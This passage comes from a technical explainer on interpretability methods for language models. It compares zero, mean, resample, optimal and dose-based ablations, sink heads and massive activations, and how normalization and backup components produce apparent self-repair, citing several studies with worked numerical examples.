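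The largest dimension, 334, looks less specific. It ranks first for both biology and mathematics, and the two subjects share eight of their top ten dimensions. Roh and colleagues describe it as a marker of subject and topic because it is high on words such as "biology" and "Krebs". But it reaches 147 on both "biology" and "mathematics", so its value does not show which subject the text is about. It also reaches 131 on "school" and 2,044 on the BOS token. Unlike the massive dimensions of LLaMA2-7B, it is large at ordinary tokens as well as at the sink.

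We therefore can't tell from size alone whether a dimension is noise or signal. A dimension with a value near 130 at most tokens adds a large constant to every uncentred vector and cosine similarity, even if its small variations carry information. Centring removes the constant and keeps the variations. If dimension 334 still separated biology from mathematics after centring, with the BOS token excluded, that would be much stronger evidence that it encodes the subject.

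## What does an ablation replace an activation with, and why does it matter?

The same activation can look essential or irrelevant, depending on what replaces it. Sun and colleagues (2024) give the clearest example. They edited the massive activations of two Llama 2 models in the layer where these first appear, which meant changing four numbers in LLaMA2-7B. They set the activations to zero in one version of the experiment and to their averages over 100 texts in the other. The accuracy column averages five question-answering benchmarks.

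| Model | Replacement | Perplexity on WikiText | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | None | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Zero | Infinite | 36.75% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Mean | 5.47 | 68.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | None | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Zero | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Mean | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Zeroing the entries left the models no better than random guessing, which would score about 40% on these benchmarks. Replacing the entries with their means did no harm.

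### Two meanings of "important"

Zeroing the massive activations shows that the model needs large values in those places, while replacing them with their means shows that those values don't need to vary with the text. The model fails without these activations, but they carry almost no information about the input. A researcher who ran only the zero ablation on a mathematics test might wrongly conclude that these four activations perform mathematical computation.

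The size of each change explains much of the difference. For the largest entry in LLaMA2-7B, zero lies 18 standard deviations from the normal value. As a control, Sun and colleagues zeroed the same number of entries of about median size, and performance did not fall. But a typical median entry averages 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.3, so zero is an ordinary value for it. The control shows that zeroing just any four entries doesn't break the model, but it didn't test moving four ordinary entries by thousands.

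*A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* reuses these two tests to check whether massive activations always act as fixed biases. Perplexity should rise sharply after zeroing if the model depends on the entries, and stay the same after mean replacement if their values are constant. Both tests are needed because a fixed bias must meet both conditions.

### What each method removes and inserts

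Li and Janson divide ablation methods by whether the replacement depends on the input. In a total ablation, the replacement doesn't depend on the input, so none of the information that the component computed about that input survives. Some of it can survive in a partial ablation. The last column of the table lists the false information that each method can insert, an effect Li and Janson call spoofing.

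| Ablation | Replacement | Information that survives | False information it can insert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | None | A value the component may never take |
| Mean | Average over a dataset | None | A blend of states that never occur together |
| Peak | Most common value in a dataset | None | The usual state, where the context calls for another |
| Noise | Original value plus random noise | Some | Values outside the normal range |
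| Resample | Value from a random other input | None | Details of the other input |
| Counterfactual | Value from a matched input | Whatever the two inputs share | The detail that differs between them |
| Optimal | Constant that does the least damage | None | As little as a constant can, but rarely none |

*Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) describes zero ablation as the most common method. It is appealing because it needs no reference data. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zero ablation for its main experiments, but calls zero an arbitrary value and says there is no reason to expect it to be neutral. It therefore repeats those experiments with mean ablation.

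Setting a component's output to zero is the same as setting it to its mean and then subtracting that mean at every position. Zero ablation is therefore mean ablation plus a fixed steering vector, the negative of the component's mean output. The larger the norm of that mean, the more of the measured damage may come from the steering.

Zero and mean ablation should give similar results when the average output has a small norm or the task is insensitive to it. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports such a case for five attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B, chosen for their effect on GSM8K. Zero ablation lowered GSM8K performance by 41% and mean ablation by 36%. On arithmetic, the drops were 60% and 55%. Both gaps are small relative to the variation between runs, so the conclusion for these heads does not depend on the replacement.

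Mean ablation avoids the arbitrary zero, but the mean can be a value that the component never takes. Suppose a neuron is at 0 on 90% of tokens and at 10 on the rest. Its mean is 1, a value that later layers have never received from it. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* proposes peak ablation, which sorts the neuron's values into narrow bins and uses the value of the fullest bin, here 0. That value is realistic on its own, but setting many neurons to their own peaks may still produce a combination that no text produces.

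The mean also depends on the reference texts. Consider a head that detects whether a text is in French. If the reference texts are all French, the head's average output still signals French, so mean ablation doesn't impair the model's French. If they are mostly English, the same ablation gives later layers the signal for English text. Mean ablation removes only what varies within the reference set, so a paper that reports mean ablation needs to name that set.

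Noise ablation involves a different compromise, because noise strong enough to remove the information also disturbs the model by pushing activations out of their usual range. Suppose an activation is 2 on true statements and 4 on false ones. If a researcher adds noise with a standard deviation of 1, a later layer that splits the values at 3 can still classify 84% of statements correctly. A standard deviation of 10 cuts this to 54%, close to guessing, but puts most values far outside the range from 2 to 4.

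Resample ablation replaces an activation with one the model computed on a different input. In the prompt about Mary giving John an apple, we might replace a head's output with its output on a sentence about Tom and Anna. The head may then promote "Anna" while the other heads still carry the names Mary and John. The prediction for "John" gets worse both because the head no longer promotes the right name and because it promotes a wrong one.

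Researchers do not use these names consistently. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* uses "resample ablation" to mean replacing an activation with its value on a matched input, which Li and Janson call "counterfactual ablation". The choice of input affects the result, because a matched input preserves most of the context, unlike a random one. Matched inputs work well when two sentences can differ in a single word, but they are hard to construct for open-ended behaviour such as writing a story.

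### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson start from the question of how well the model could have done without a component. They measure damage as the average loss $\mathcal{L}$ of the ablated model relative to the original model's own predictions, on a set of inputs $D$. If $M_A(X,a)$ is the model's output on input $X$ when component $A$ has the value $a$, the optimal constant is

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_{X\sim D}\,\mathcal{L}\big(M_A(X,a),\,M(X)\big)$$

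Their search for this constant starts from the mean.

No other total ablation can do less damage than $a^*$. Zero and mean ablation also insert constants, so $a^*$ is by definition at least as good as either. Resample ablation inserts a random value that is independent of the input, so its damage is an average over constants, which cannot be lower than the damage from the best constant. For example, if one value gives a loss of 0.2 and another gives 0.6, choosing between them with equal probability gives an average loss of 0.4, while always using the first gives 0.2.

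Their argument about spoofing follows from this. Every total ablation deletes everything the component computed about the input, so if one does more damage than $a^*$, the extra damage must come from what the replacement inserted.

By this measure, spoofing causes most of the damage. Li and Janson ablated attention heads and MLP blocks in GPT-2 small on the task of predicting who receives the apple. The first row of the table shows the damage from optimal ablation as a share of the damage from each other method, for the median component. The second row shows how closely each method's ranking of components matched the ranking from counterfactual ablation, with 1 meaning a perfect match.

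| | Zero | Resample | Mean | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage from optimal ablation, as a share | 11% | 18% | 33% | 100% |
| Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.91 |

For the median component, zero ablation did about nine times as much damage as the best constant. It also changed the components' ranking, so a researcher who used it to find the most important heads could have picked different ones. Optimal ablation gives the lowest damage by construction, so low damage alone would not make it the best measure. Its agreement with counterfactual ablation is better evidence, because counterfactual ablation does not search for a harmless value, but that agreement comes from one task in a small, old model.

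Optimal ablation also has limitations. Replacing the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B with their means leaves the model almost unchanged, so replacing them with the best constant would too, and the method would rate them as unimportant. That rating is correct in the sense that they carry little information about the input, but very misleading if it is taken to mean that the model doesn't need them. The French detector would also score near zero on French test texts, since a constant can supply "French" every time. The definition also doesn't restrict $a^*$ to the component's normal range, so the least harmful constant may still be off-distribution.

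### Averaging over positions

Mean ablation is safe for massive activations only if the average covers the right tokens. Sun and colleagues averaged each massive activation over texts, so the first token received a value typical of first tokens. Many researchers instead average over all positions as well. Take a dimension that is 2,557 at the first token and 0.2 at the other 99 tokens of a text. The average is

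$$\frac{2557 + 99 \times 0.2}{100} \approx 26$$

Writing this value into the dimension at every position removes 99% of the sink token's massive activation, which is nearly a zero ablation, so the token no longer stands out. It also gives every other token a value about 130 times its usual one. The same procedure writes about −15 into the second massive dimension, which averages −1,507 at the first token. Together, the two changes add a vector of length 30 to each ordinary token. If ordinary tokens have a norm of 30, as in the earlier LLaMA2-7B example, each turns by about 45° towards the direction of the sink token.

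A researcher could attribute the resulting collapse to information lost from the ablated layer. The result would also depend on the length of the reference texts, because the average is 128 with 20 tokens per text but only 0.8 with 4,096. Two groups that both report "mean ablation" of the same layer could be making quite different edits.

Taking the median over positions gives 0.2, which suits ordinary tokens but removes the massive activation from the sink. A separate average for each position handles the first token, but in LLaMA2-7B the first full stop or newline also has massive activations, and it can appear anywhere. Suppose its massive activation is 800, and 5% of the reference texts have their first full stop at position 12. The average at position 12 is then about 40, which is far too low for those texts and too high for the rest. Averaging sink tokens and ordinary tokens separately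 avoids both errors.

This problem affects the residual stream and the output of the early MLP block that writes the massive activations. It matters much less for a middle-layer block, which adds little to the dimensions where they occur.

### The dose of an ablation

Even a realistic replacement can strengthen a signal that the researcher meant to remove. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, give a way to measure this. They use pairs of prompts that differ in one fact, such as a true statement and a false version of it. Suppose a neuron has the value $a$ on the prompt under test and $a'$ on its partner. With the midpoint $m = (a + a')/2$ and the contrast $\Delta = a' - a$, replacing the neuron's value with $v$ gives a dose of

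$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron at its original value. A dose of 0 puts it halfway between that value and its partner's, where it favours neither version. A dose of −1 gives it the partner's value, so it signals the opposite answer at normal strength. Doses beyond ±1 exaggerate the signal for one answer or the other.

Suppose a neuron's activation is 2 on a true statement and 4 on the false version. The midpoint is 3, and the contrast is +2 for the true statement and −2 for the false one.

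| Replacement | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---|---|
| None | +1 | +1 |
| Midpoint, 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Partner's value | −1 | −1 |
| Mean of some reference texts, 3.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Zero | +3 | −3 |

Zeroing the neuron pushes the model toward "true" instead of removing the neuron's influence, because later layers treat low values as "true" and zero is lower than either normal value. The edit triples the correct signal on the true statement and replaces the correct signal on the false one with a wrong signal at three times the normal strength. A researcher who tested only true statements would conclude that the neuron had been hurting the model's performance, while one who tested only false statements would conclude that the model depended on it.

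Averaging the margin over both kinds of statement can hide the problem. Suppose the correct answer's score exceeds the wrong answer's by $1 + 2\lambda$, with $2\lambda$ coming from the neuron and 1 from the rest of the model. The unedited model ($\lambda = 1$) has a margin of 3 on both kinds of statement. Setting the neuron to the midpoint ($\lambda = 0$) lowers both margins to 1, so the model still answers everything correctly. Zeroing the neuron ($\lambda = 3$ for one kind and $-3$ for the other) gives margins of 7 and −5. The average margin is 1, the same as with the midpoint, but accuracy falls to 50%. In real models the margins would probably change less, because Ahmad and colleagues found that the response of later components is roughly linear between −1 and +1 and flattens at more negative doses.

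They applied the formula to the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. In each model, one or two neurons account for more than half of the verdict on whether a statement is true. Mean ablation was neutral on average because the reference set contained equal numbers of true and false statements, but its dose on single pairs reached a magnitude of 5.1. Zero ablation is neutral only for pairs whose midpoint is zero. These neurons rarely rest at zero, so its dose was generally off-centre and varied from pair to pair.

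Resample ablation replaces an activation with its value from another statement. A value from a statement of the same class gives a dose near +1, which changes little, and one from the other class gives a dose near −1, which reverses the signal. The dose is therefore neutral on average, but in almost no individual run. An equal split between exactly +1 and −1 would give the doses a variance of 1, and the measured variances ran from 1.35 to 2.48.

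The same pattern appeared when Ahmad and colleagues mean-ablated two attention heads in GPT-2 small on the apple task. The median doses were 0.03 and 0.00, but 40% of prompt pairs fell outside ±1 for one head and 8% for the other. The medians alone would not show this difference.

A dose can be large even when the new activation is normal for the neuron. If the neuron is at 2.9 on one statement and 3.1 on its partner, a reference mean of 3.5 gives doses of −5 and +5 because the contrast between the two statements is tiny. Yet 3.5 is an ordinary value for this neuron, and the edit moves it by only 0.6 or 0.4. Ahmad and colleagues treat doses from −1 to +1 as the window of natural activations, but that window covers only the values between the pair's two activations. To tell whether an edit is off-distribution, a researcher should also compare the new value with the neuron's full range.

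The formula's dose is undefined for a massive activation at the first token when two prompts differ only in later words. The first token cannot attend to later ones, so its activation is identical in both prompts and the contrast is zero. The activation carries no information about the differing fact, so any effect of zeroing it on the verdict comes entirely from disturbing the model's computation.

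Ahmad and colleagues developed the dose axis to explain self-repair, in which later components seem to compensate for an ablation. Their main evidence comes from one true-or-false task, and the axis requires matched pairs, which many behaviours lack. Where pairs exist, researchers can compute the dose from the activations alone, before running an ablation.

### Can a model do without its sink heads?

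The ablations discussed so far can make a component look more important than it is. Ablating a head with an attention sink may instead make the head look less important than it is. In *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) removed one attention head at a time from Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B by zeroing the weights that carry its output to the residual stream, then measured accuracy on MMLU. Removing a head that gave most of its attention to the first token consistently left accuracy near its original level. Removing other heads had more varied effects and sometimes lowered accuracy. The pattern held best in deep layers. In the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, some heads attended strongly to the first token and still mattered.

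A null result from zero ablation is stronger evidence than a drop in accuracy. Zeroing removes the head's information and may also add a disturbance, so if accuracy barely changes, the model probably needed neither the information nor the head's average output for the test. Li and Janson's inequality supports this inference, since replacing the head's output with the best constant can do no more damage than replacing it with zero. But the inequality applies to changes in the model's predictions, and multiple-choice accuracy can stay the same while the probabilities behind the answers shift.

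The result is also less surprising than it looks, because sink tokens usually have small value vectors, so zeroing a sink head removes only a small output. Output size may be a better guide than the attention pattern to which heads are inactive. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) found that, on average, more than 12% of heads can be zeroed while MMLU accuracy stays within 1% of its original level. A criterion based on first-token attention identified fewer than 5% of heads as inactive. In most of the models, the average norm of a head's output was the best signal of inactivity.

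Sok and colleagues conclude that sink heads are redundant and absorb surplus attention. Their own tests limit that conclusion. Removing the eighth of heads that attended most to the first token barely changed MMLU accuracy but hurt performance on other tasks.

| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval | Perplexity on WikiText |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 59.7% → 59.4% | 39.2% → 26.3% | 34.8% → 34.1% | 10.2 → 11.3 |
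| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.3% → 63.4% | 49.1% → 44.5% | 36.6% → 32.9% | 7.7 → 11.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 70.1% → 69.0% | 86.1% → 31.7% | 75.0% → 54.3% | 17.3 → 19.9 |

Qwen3-4B lost one point on MMLU and 54 points on school mathematics. One likely reason is that an MMLU answer is a single choice, while a mathematics solution is a long text in which an early mistake can make the rest wrong. An extra error rate of 1% per token would barely affect one-token answers, but it would leave only 37% of 100-token answers free of these extra errors.

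Another likely reason is that Sok and colleagues measured first-token attention on MMLU questions, so they selected heads that were idle on MMLU. Such heads can still be active on other kinds of text. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) describes a head in layer 16 of Llama 2-7B that is dormant on Wikipedia text but active on code from GitHub. Zeroing the head's value vectors clearly raised the model's loss on the code.

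Removing a sink head also has a different effect from removing its sink. Suppose a head gives 80% of its attention to the first token, whose value vector is close to zero, and 20% to ordinary tokens. Zeroing the head removes its small output. Blocking its attention to the first token makes the remaining weights sum to one, so the head's output becomes five times as large. Blocking therefore changes the output four times as much as zeroing does. A model can work well with many sink heads removed and still depend on the sink to keep those heads' outputs small when they are present. This is consistent with the damage that Barbero and colleagues saw when they removed the BOS token.

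Single-head tests can miss functions that several heads share. If either of two heads can supply the same fact, removing only one has no effect, so testing them separately makes both look unnecessary. Small losses can also add up. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing more than 100 sink heads together lowered its MMLU score by 1.9 points, an average of less than 0.02 points per head, which is too small for any single-head test to detect.

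Comparing a head with other heads is just as necessary when ablating it does lower the model's score. In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) zeroed the supposed reasoning heads of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and its score on a 2024 mathematics contest fell from 30.0% to 26.6%. Zeroing heads linked to trivia questions lowered the score to zero.

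## How does normalization hide the effect of an ablation?

Ablating a useful head sometimes barely changes the output because later computation offsets the loss, an effect called self-repair. Some of it comes from other heads and MLP blocks, but some comes from normalization alone. Removing a head's output usually reduces the norm of the residual stream, and the final normalization then scales up everything that remains, including the logit the head was supporting. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) derives a formula for this effect and measures it in several models.

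### How rescaling offsets a lost contribution

The final normalization divides the stream $h$ by a factor $S$ proportional to the norm of $h$. If $L$ is the output vector of the correct next token, that token's logit is $h \cdot L / S$. A head that adds $w$ to the stream has a direct effect of $w \cdot L / S$ on the logit, which excludes any effect it has through later components.

The simplest case is a head with no other head or MLP block after it. An ablation changes its output by $\Delta w$ and the normalization factor from $S$ to $S'$, so the new logit is

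$$\text{logit}' = \frac{(h + \Delta w)\cdot L}{S'} = \frac{S}{S'}\,\big(\text{logit} + \Delta\text{DE}\big)$$

where $\Delta\text{DE} = \Delta w \cdot L / S$ is the change in direct effect, measured with the original factor. Subtracting the old logit gives Rushing and Nanda's formula:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

If the norm stays the same, the logit falls by the direct effect that the ablation removes. If the norm shrinks, the ratio $S/S'$ exceeds 1 and the first term raises a positive logit. That term scales the whole logit, most of which comes from other components, so a tiny rescaling can cancel the loss of the head's direct effect. The table shows the result when an ablation removes a direct effect of 0.3 and the ratio is 1.02.

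| Logit before | Gain from rescaling the old logit | Loss of direct effect | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | +0.100 | −0.306 | −0.206 |
| 15 | +0.300 | −0.306 | −0.006 |
| 20 | +0.400 | −0.306 | +0.094 |

The head seems to contribute nothing at a logit of 15, and seems to have been hurting the prediction at 20. Rushing and Nanda measure self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in direct effect. In the middle row, self-repair is 0.294, or 98% of the head's contribution, although no other component's output changed.

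A single logit is a poor measure here because normalization rescales the competing tokens' logits too. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, its main rival has 12, and the head contributes nothing to the rival's logit. After the ablation the logits are 14.994 and 12.24, so the gap falls from 3 to 2.754. That drop of 0.246 is most of the lost 0.3, while the correct token's logit falls by only 0.006. Rescaling hides more of the loss when the gap is larger. With a gap of 10 logits, a ratio of 1.02 adds 0.2 back.

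### Why the stream gets shorter

Suppose a head writes a vector one tenth as long as the residual stream, with a cosine similarity of 0.25 to it. Zeroing the head shortens the stream by 2%, which gives the ratio of 1.02 in the example. If the head's output were perpendicular to everything else in the stream, the ratio would be only 1.005. Rushing and Nanda suggest that heads often align with the stream because several components push towards the same prediction. This is especially likely at tokens where the head has a large direct effect.

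Resample ablation shortens the stream less because it replaces the removed vector with another. If the replacement has the same length but is unrelated to the rest of the stream, the ratio in the example falls from 1.02 to about 1.015.

Rushing and Nanda measured these ratios for a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, which they picked as a clear example. In Pythia models, each layer's attention and MLP blocks run in parallel, so only the final normalization comes after a last-layer head. They ran the model on a million tokens of its training data and kept the 2% of tokens where the head had the largest direct effect. The ratio exceeded 1 on 90.66% of these tokens with resample ablation, 98.75% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation.

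For another head in the same layer, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head's direct effect was positive. Rushing and Nanda report that zeroing a last-layer head can reduce the residual stream's norm by around 5%, which can hide a direct effect of 0.75 at a logit of 15. The choice of ablation method doesn't always matter this much, since all three methods gave similar ratios for one head in GPT-2 small.

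### How much self-repair comes from normalization?

Rushing and Nanda ablated heads one at a time in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models to see how common self-repair is. They used resample ablation on about a million tokens for most models and fewer for the rest. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied widely. For the same head, it could be far less than the direct effect at one token and exceed it at another.

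They then added up the changes in the direct effects of all later heads and MLP blocks, and attributed the remaining self-repair to normalization. They conclude that normalization may account for around 30% of self-repair, but they calculated this figure by dividing normalization's part by the ablated head's direct effect, not by the total self-repair. If self-repair restored 60% of a head's direct effect, and normalization alone restored 30% of that direct effect, normalization would account for half of the self-repair.

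The average also depends on Rushing and Nanda's choice to limit each token's percentage to between 0 and 100 before averaging. Suppose normalization restores 400% of the direct effect at three tokens out of ten and worsens the loss by 200% at the other seven. The limited values average 30%, but the original values average −20%. Rushing and Nanda treat the figure as a sign that the effect exists rather than a precise estimate.

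In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) measured more exactly how much normalization compensates for an ablation, using a version of the apple task. They zeroed the heads that retrieve the correct name and measured the gap between its logit and that of the wrong name. With ten heads ablated in GPT-2 XL, the rest of the model restored 0.97 logits of this gap. Heads that normally suppress the correct name restored 0.32 by suppressing it less, and all other heads and MLP blocks restored 0.51. Normalization accounted for the remaining 0.14 or so, about 14% of the total. It never restored more than 0.21 logits however many heads they ablated, and beyond about 140 heads it made the damage slightly worse.

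The outcome measure probably explains part of the difference from Rushing and Nanda's figure. The gap between the two names' logits was about 4.5 in the intact model. A 3% rescaling adds about 0.14 to that gap, but 0.45 to a single logit of 15.

### What else offsets the loss?

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair between whole layers of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla 7B. When they ablated an attention layer while the model completed factual statements, a later attention layer's direct effect sometimes grew. Late MLP blocks often lower the logit of the most probable token, and they lowered it less after the ablation.

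Rushing and Nanda traced this MLP effect to individual neurons. If a head adds 1 to a logit and this causes a later neuron to subtract 0.7, removing the head removes both changes, and the logit falls by only 0.3. In Llama-7B, the most active repairing neuron in the last MLP block restored at least 10% of one head's direct effect in more than 40% of cases. The neurons that do this vary with the text. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten repairing neurons at more than 16% of tokens.

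Ahmad and colleagues argue that an ablation doesn't switch such components on. In their account, the components already respond to the ablated signal in the intact model, and the ablation only changes how much signal reaches them. Their evidence comes from the true-or-false task, where they varied the dose $\lambda$ on the one or two neurons that carry most of the verdict. They measured a later component's contribution $E_r$ by giving it its value from the opposite statement and recording how far the margin for the correct verdict fell. Between $\lambda = -1$ and $\lambda = +1$, the contribution followed a straight line:

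$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda$$

Here $\text{own}_r$ is the contribution when the main neurons favour neither answer, and $\gamma_r$ is the strength of the coupling to them. Ahmad and colleagues call a component with a negative $\gamma_r$ a counterweight, because its contribution rises as the main signal weakens, and one with a positive $\gamma_r$ a relay.

One neuron in the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B is a counterweight that can look like a repair mechanism. With an $\text{own}_r$ of −1.79 and a $\gamma_r$ of −1.16, it lowers the correct verdict's margin by 2.95 logits in the intact model, but by only 1.79 at a dose of zero. An ablation study would count the 1.16-logit difference as repair, although the neuron still lowers the margin.

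Of the 81 components that the main neurons could influence, 68 had a coupling reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then tested them at +½ and −½. At those doses, the lines explained 65% to 91% of the variance, depending on the model. This rules out a sudden switch for most components, but another smooth curve might fit equally well. The mix of counterweights and relays may be unusual, because the researchers selected components that promote or suppress words such as "true" and "wrong".

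*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found a similarly gradual response in GPT-2 small. Three heads contribute most to naming the recipient in the apple task, and earlier research had identified eight backup heads. Gong and colleagues scaled down the three main heads' outputs in steps of 25% and measured how much extra damage ablating a backup head caused. The average damage rose in almost equal steps, from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104 logits. Together, the backups already contributed 0.57 logits to the gap between the names before the three main heads were ablated, and they contributed 1.68 afterward.

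If repair comes from existing couplings, models with weaker couplings should repair less, and Gupta and colleagues found this pattern across models of different sizes. The heads that suppress the correct name lowered that name's lead by about 1.1 logits in Pythia-410M and 0.2 in Pythia-12B. When an ablation removed 0.5 logits of direct effect, the smaller model restored about 0.55 and the larger one about 0.12. A researcher who compared only the damage at the output might conclude that the larger model relies more on the ablated heads, even though the ablation removed the same direct effect from both.

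### Why do the estimates differ?

Ahmad and colleagues also checked whether normalization could explain the changes they saw, and concluded that it accounts for at most 4.5% of them. They measured a different quantity from Rushing and Nanda, so this result does not necessarily contradict the latter's 30%.

| Study | Intervention | Outcome | Normalization's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rushing and Nanda | Replace one head's output with its output on other text | Logit of the correct token | About 30% of the head's direct effect |
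| Gupta and colleagues | Zero ten heads | Gap between two names | About 14% of total repair |
| Ahmad and colleagues | Move one or two neurons towards the opposite answer | One later neuron's contribution to the verdict | At most 4.5% of the change in that contribution |

The 4.5% comes from the Qwen neuron described above. Its contribution on true statements was −2.86 in the intact model. At a dose of −7, the strongest tested, the ratio $S/S'$ was 0.89, so rescaling alone would shrink the contribution's magnitude by 11%, raising it by about 0.31. The actual increase was 6.94. In half of the 12 cases examined, rescaling would have moved the contribution in the wrong direction. Rescaling also can't explain why some neurons went from opposing the correct verdict to supporting it, because multiplying by a positive number never changes a sign.

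Normalization's share was bound to be small on this measure because the rescaling acts on one neuron's contribution, whereas in Rushing and Nanda's formula it acts on the whole logit. A ratio of 1.02 adds 0.3 to a logit of 15 but changes a contribution of −2.86 by 0.06.

Zeroing a component usually shortens the stream, but Ahmad and colleagues instead replaced the main neurons' values with ones that favour the opposite answer. At high doses this inserts a large opposing vector, which can lengthen the stream, as it did for true statements in Qwen and Gemma. They say their check doesn't apply to deletions, for which they would still hold the normalization factor fixed. Their result is good evidence that couplings between components can produce self-repair without normalization, but it doesn't show that normalization is unimportant when a researcher zeroes a head.

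### What does freezing normalization isolate?

Researchers freeze normalization by saving the normalization factors from the intact run and reusing them in the ablated run. If only the final normalization follows the ablated head, freezing makes $S'$ equal to $S$, and the logit changes by exactly as much as the direct effect does.

Gong and colleagues froze the scaling factors of every LayerNorm in GPT-2 small to test their method for finding backup heads. The method ranks each head by how much its ablation effect grows once the three main heads are removed. Without freezing, a randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94.1% of the time. With freezing, this rose to 98.3%. The backups kept 81% of their growth, while the average growth of the other heads fell from about zero to below zero. Rescaling had therefore made unrelated heads look more important, but it had not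 created the backups' signal. The 19% the backups lost is not comparable with the shares in the table, because the score uses squared changes in the output.

Freezing normalization removes only the rescaling. Later heads and MLP blocks still respond to the change in the stream's direction, so most self-repair can remain. Removing those responses requires fixing the later components' outputs too. Gupta and colleagues did this for selected heads in Pythia-410M, after an ablation that removed 0.80 logits of direct effect. The logit gap between the names normally grew by 0.07 after the ablation, but it shrank by 0.73 when they fixed the backup and suppression heads at their intact outputs, so the response of a few heads had hidden nearly all of the loss in that model.

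Gradient-based methods, which estimate a component's importance without ablating it, need a similar correction. They multiply the component's output $w$ by the gradient of the logit, which for RMSNorm gives

$$w\cdot\nabla_h\,\text{logit} = \text{DE} - \text{logit}\,\frac{w\cdot h}{\lVert h\rVert^2}$$

If a head has a direct effect of 0.3 on a logit of 15 and supplies 2% of the stream's length, its estimated importance is 0.3 − (0.02 × 15) = 0. The estimates for all components also sum to zero, because scaling the whole stream leaves the logit unchanged. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) avoids this by treating the normalization factor as a constant when it computes gradients, which leaves only the direct effect at the final normalization.

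Freezing works well when the ratio is close to 1, but massive activations can make it very large. In the earlier example of a sink token with two massive activations, RMSNorm shrinks the other entries to about 0.004. If a researcher zeroes the two large entries, RMSNorm scales the others up to about 1, roughly 235 times their usual size. Freezing the factor keeps them at about 0.004, but the next block then receives a vector of length 0.3 where it normally receives one of length 64. With or without freezing, the block's input is far outside the model's normal range.

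The problem also arises in newer architectures. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (Su, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studied models that mix ordinary attention with a linear form that needs less compute. Zeroing only the four largest entries at the input to each ordinary attention layer cut average accuracy by 22% to 64%. An edit like this both removes the large entries and amplifies everything else. Besides freezing the normalization factor, Rushing and Nanda suggest avoiding zero ablation. The second option is better for massive activations, because replacing them with their usual values leaves the normalization factor almost unchanged.

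## Can an intervention give the right answer through the wrong mechanism?

An intervention can produce the expected answer through a part of the network that ordinary text never activates, which Grant and colleagues call a hidden pathway. Researchers cannot tell from the output alone which route produced the answer. Measuring how far the edited activation lies from natural ones helps very little, while tests of what happens in later layers work better.

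### How do patched activations leave the natural range?

Patching inserts only values from real runs, which makes it seem safer than steering, but the resulting combination of values can still be new. Suppose two neurons always have equal values, both 1 on one prompt and both 3 on another. Copying only the first neuron's value from the second prompt into the run on the first gives (3, 1), a pair the model never produces on its own.

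Grant and colleagues prove a geometric version of this. Suppose the activations for one class of inputs fill a disc of radius $r$ around a centre $c$. Take two of them, $c + u$ and $c + v$, and combine the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of the other. The squared distance of the result from the centre is $u_1^2 + v_2^2$. Neither $u$ nor $v$ is longer than $r$, but each can put all of its length into a different coordinate. With $u = (r, 0)$ and $v = (0, r)$, the patched point lies at a distance of

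$$\sqrt{r^2 + r^2} = r\sqrt{2}$$

which is 41% beyond the edge of the class.

The proof shows only that some patches must leave the class. If both points are drawn uniformly from the disc, about 9% of patches land outside it. The only convex shape that keeps every patch inside is a box with sides parallel to the axes, because only in such a box does the value of one coordinate not limit the others.

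Grant and colleagues also measured the departure for three common methods. Mean-difference patching adds the difference between two groups' mean activations. The second method replaces an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it, which is a sum of a few learned directions. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradient descent to learn which directions to patch so that the model gives the expected answer. They tested the first two methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and DAS on a different Llama-based model with 7 billion parameters.

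Grant and colleagues compared edited and natural activations using the earth mover's distance, the average distance that the points in one set must move to match the other. For all three methods, this distance was larger than the distance between comparable sets of natural activations. Even the autoencoder's reconstructions diverged, although they are not meant to change anything. They stress that this doesn't make the methods' conclusions wrong, because some departures do no harm.

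### When is a departure harmful?

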